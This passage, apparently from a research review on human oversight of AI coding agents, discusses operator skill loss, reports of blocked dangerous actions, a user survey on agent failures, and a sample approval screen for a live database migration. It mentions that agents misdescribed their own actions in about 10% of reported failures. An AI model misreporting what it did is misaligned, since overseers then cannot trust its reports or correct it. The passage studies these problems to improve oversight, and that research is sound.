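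Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. Operators have to do their own work while following more output than they can read, and they get less practice at the task they supervise. A developer who hasn't written a migration for a year may not recognise a bad one, however good the preview is. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop if companies train agents on users' approvals, since tired users could reward plans that are easy to skim. Much of their evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation and AI use.

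### Reporting blocked actions and near misses

After a run, the agent's software could report which dangerous actions the check blocked. But a message like "8 dangerous actions blocked" could make a developer more cautious about the agent or more confident in the check. The developer also needs the check's miss rate to estimate how many dangerous actions got through. With eight blocked, that number is probably about one if the check misses 11% of dangerous actions and about 34 if it misses 81%.

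The closest evidence on how such reports affect delegation is a survey in which Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about different kinds of agent failure. People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They were also about 0.9 points more willing to keep delegating.

Frequent reports of near misses might therefore make danger seem normal. However, people who had suffered a severe failure may have stopped using agents, so the survey would have missed them. Reading that a check blocked a deletion is also different from dealing with an actual deletion.

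The users expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice, which is a good reason to report them. The report should come from the system's own records, because the agent misdescribed its own actions in about 10% of the failures on Reddit. It could also offer a new restriction beside each near miss. Survey participants who had experienced a failure tended to propose better instructions or more checking, while those who only imagined one were more likely to propose changing permissions. An agent can't overlook permissions as easily as it can an instruction.

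A company could also measure how well operators review prompts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether people catch them. A developer who learned that they had approved three of the last four planted requests, all harmless, would see how little protection their review provides. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer might use the results to judge staff.

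### A screen for the live database

Suppose the shop's developer has tested the address migration and now points the agent at the live database. The agent first runs the migration on a private copy. When the developer returns, they see a screen with the elements below. The details are invented.

| What the developer sees | Reason for including it | Evidence with agents? |
|---|---|---|
| "LIVE ORDERS DATABASE", in a layout that test prompts never use | Vance and colleagues found that changing a warning's appearance preserved attention | No, borrowed from phone warnings |
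| The request, shown only after the rehearsal and when the developer returns | Jenkins and colleagues found that interruptions reduced attention | No, borrowed from computer security |
| "You asked: split the addresses and lose no customer data" | Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals when people saw the instructions and a log | Yes, though not separately from the log |
| "This deletes the old address column. In rehearsal, 312 of 48,000 addresses lost a line" | Hossain and colleagues tested statements of consequences | Yes, but the added benefit is uncertain |
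| "The agent assumed that the last line is always the postcode" | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that some people used listed assumptions to find errors | Yes, in very small studies |
| "Last backup: 2 a.m. Restoring it would lose 140 newer orders" | Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether recovery is possible | No, a proposal based on research with practitioners |
| "The automatic check does not test whether addresses are split correctly" | In the model, overestimating a check increases harm | No |

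The developer opens the list of 312 addresses and finds that they all end with a country, which the agent mistook for a postcode. The screen offers three choices: leave the live database alone, run the migration as planned, or run it but keep the old column. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, some participants asked for options other than accepting or rejecting an action. The developer sends the migration back for correction and keeps the old column when the corrected version runs.

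The approval covers only the commands from the corrected rehearsal. If the agent tries anything else, it has to stop and ask again. Afterwards, the developer gets a short report of what changed, what the check blocked and whether any addresses are incomplete.

This screen could itself encourage risk compensation, because a careful rehearsal and a detailed preview may make the developer feel safe enough to hand over more live migrations. A company could test for this with a randomised trial like the one suggested for undo, and ask the developers how many of 100 similar migrations would lose data. If the screen lowers their estimate from ten to two, but actual losses fall only from ten to six, then it makes them underestimate the risk, as the "Protected" label does.
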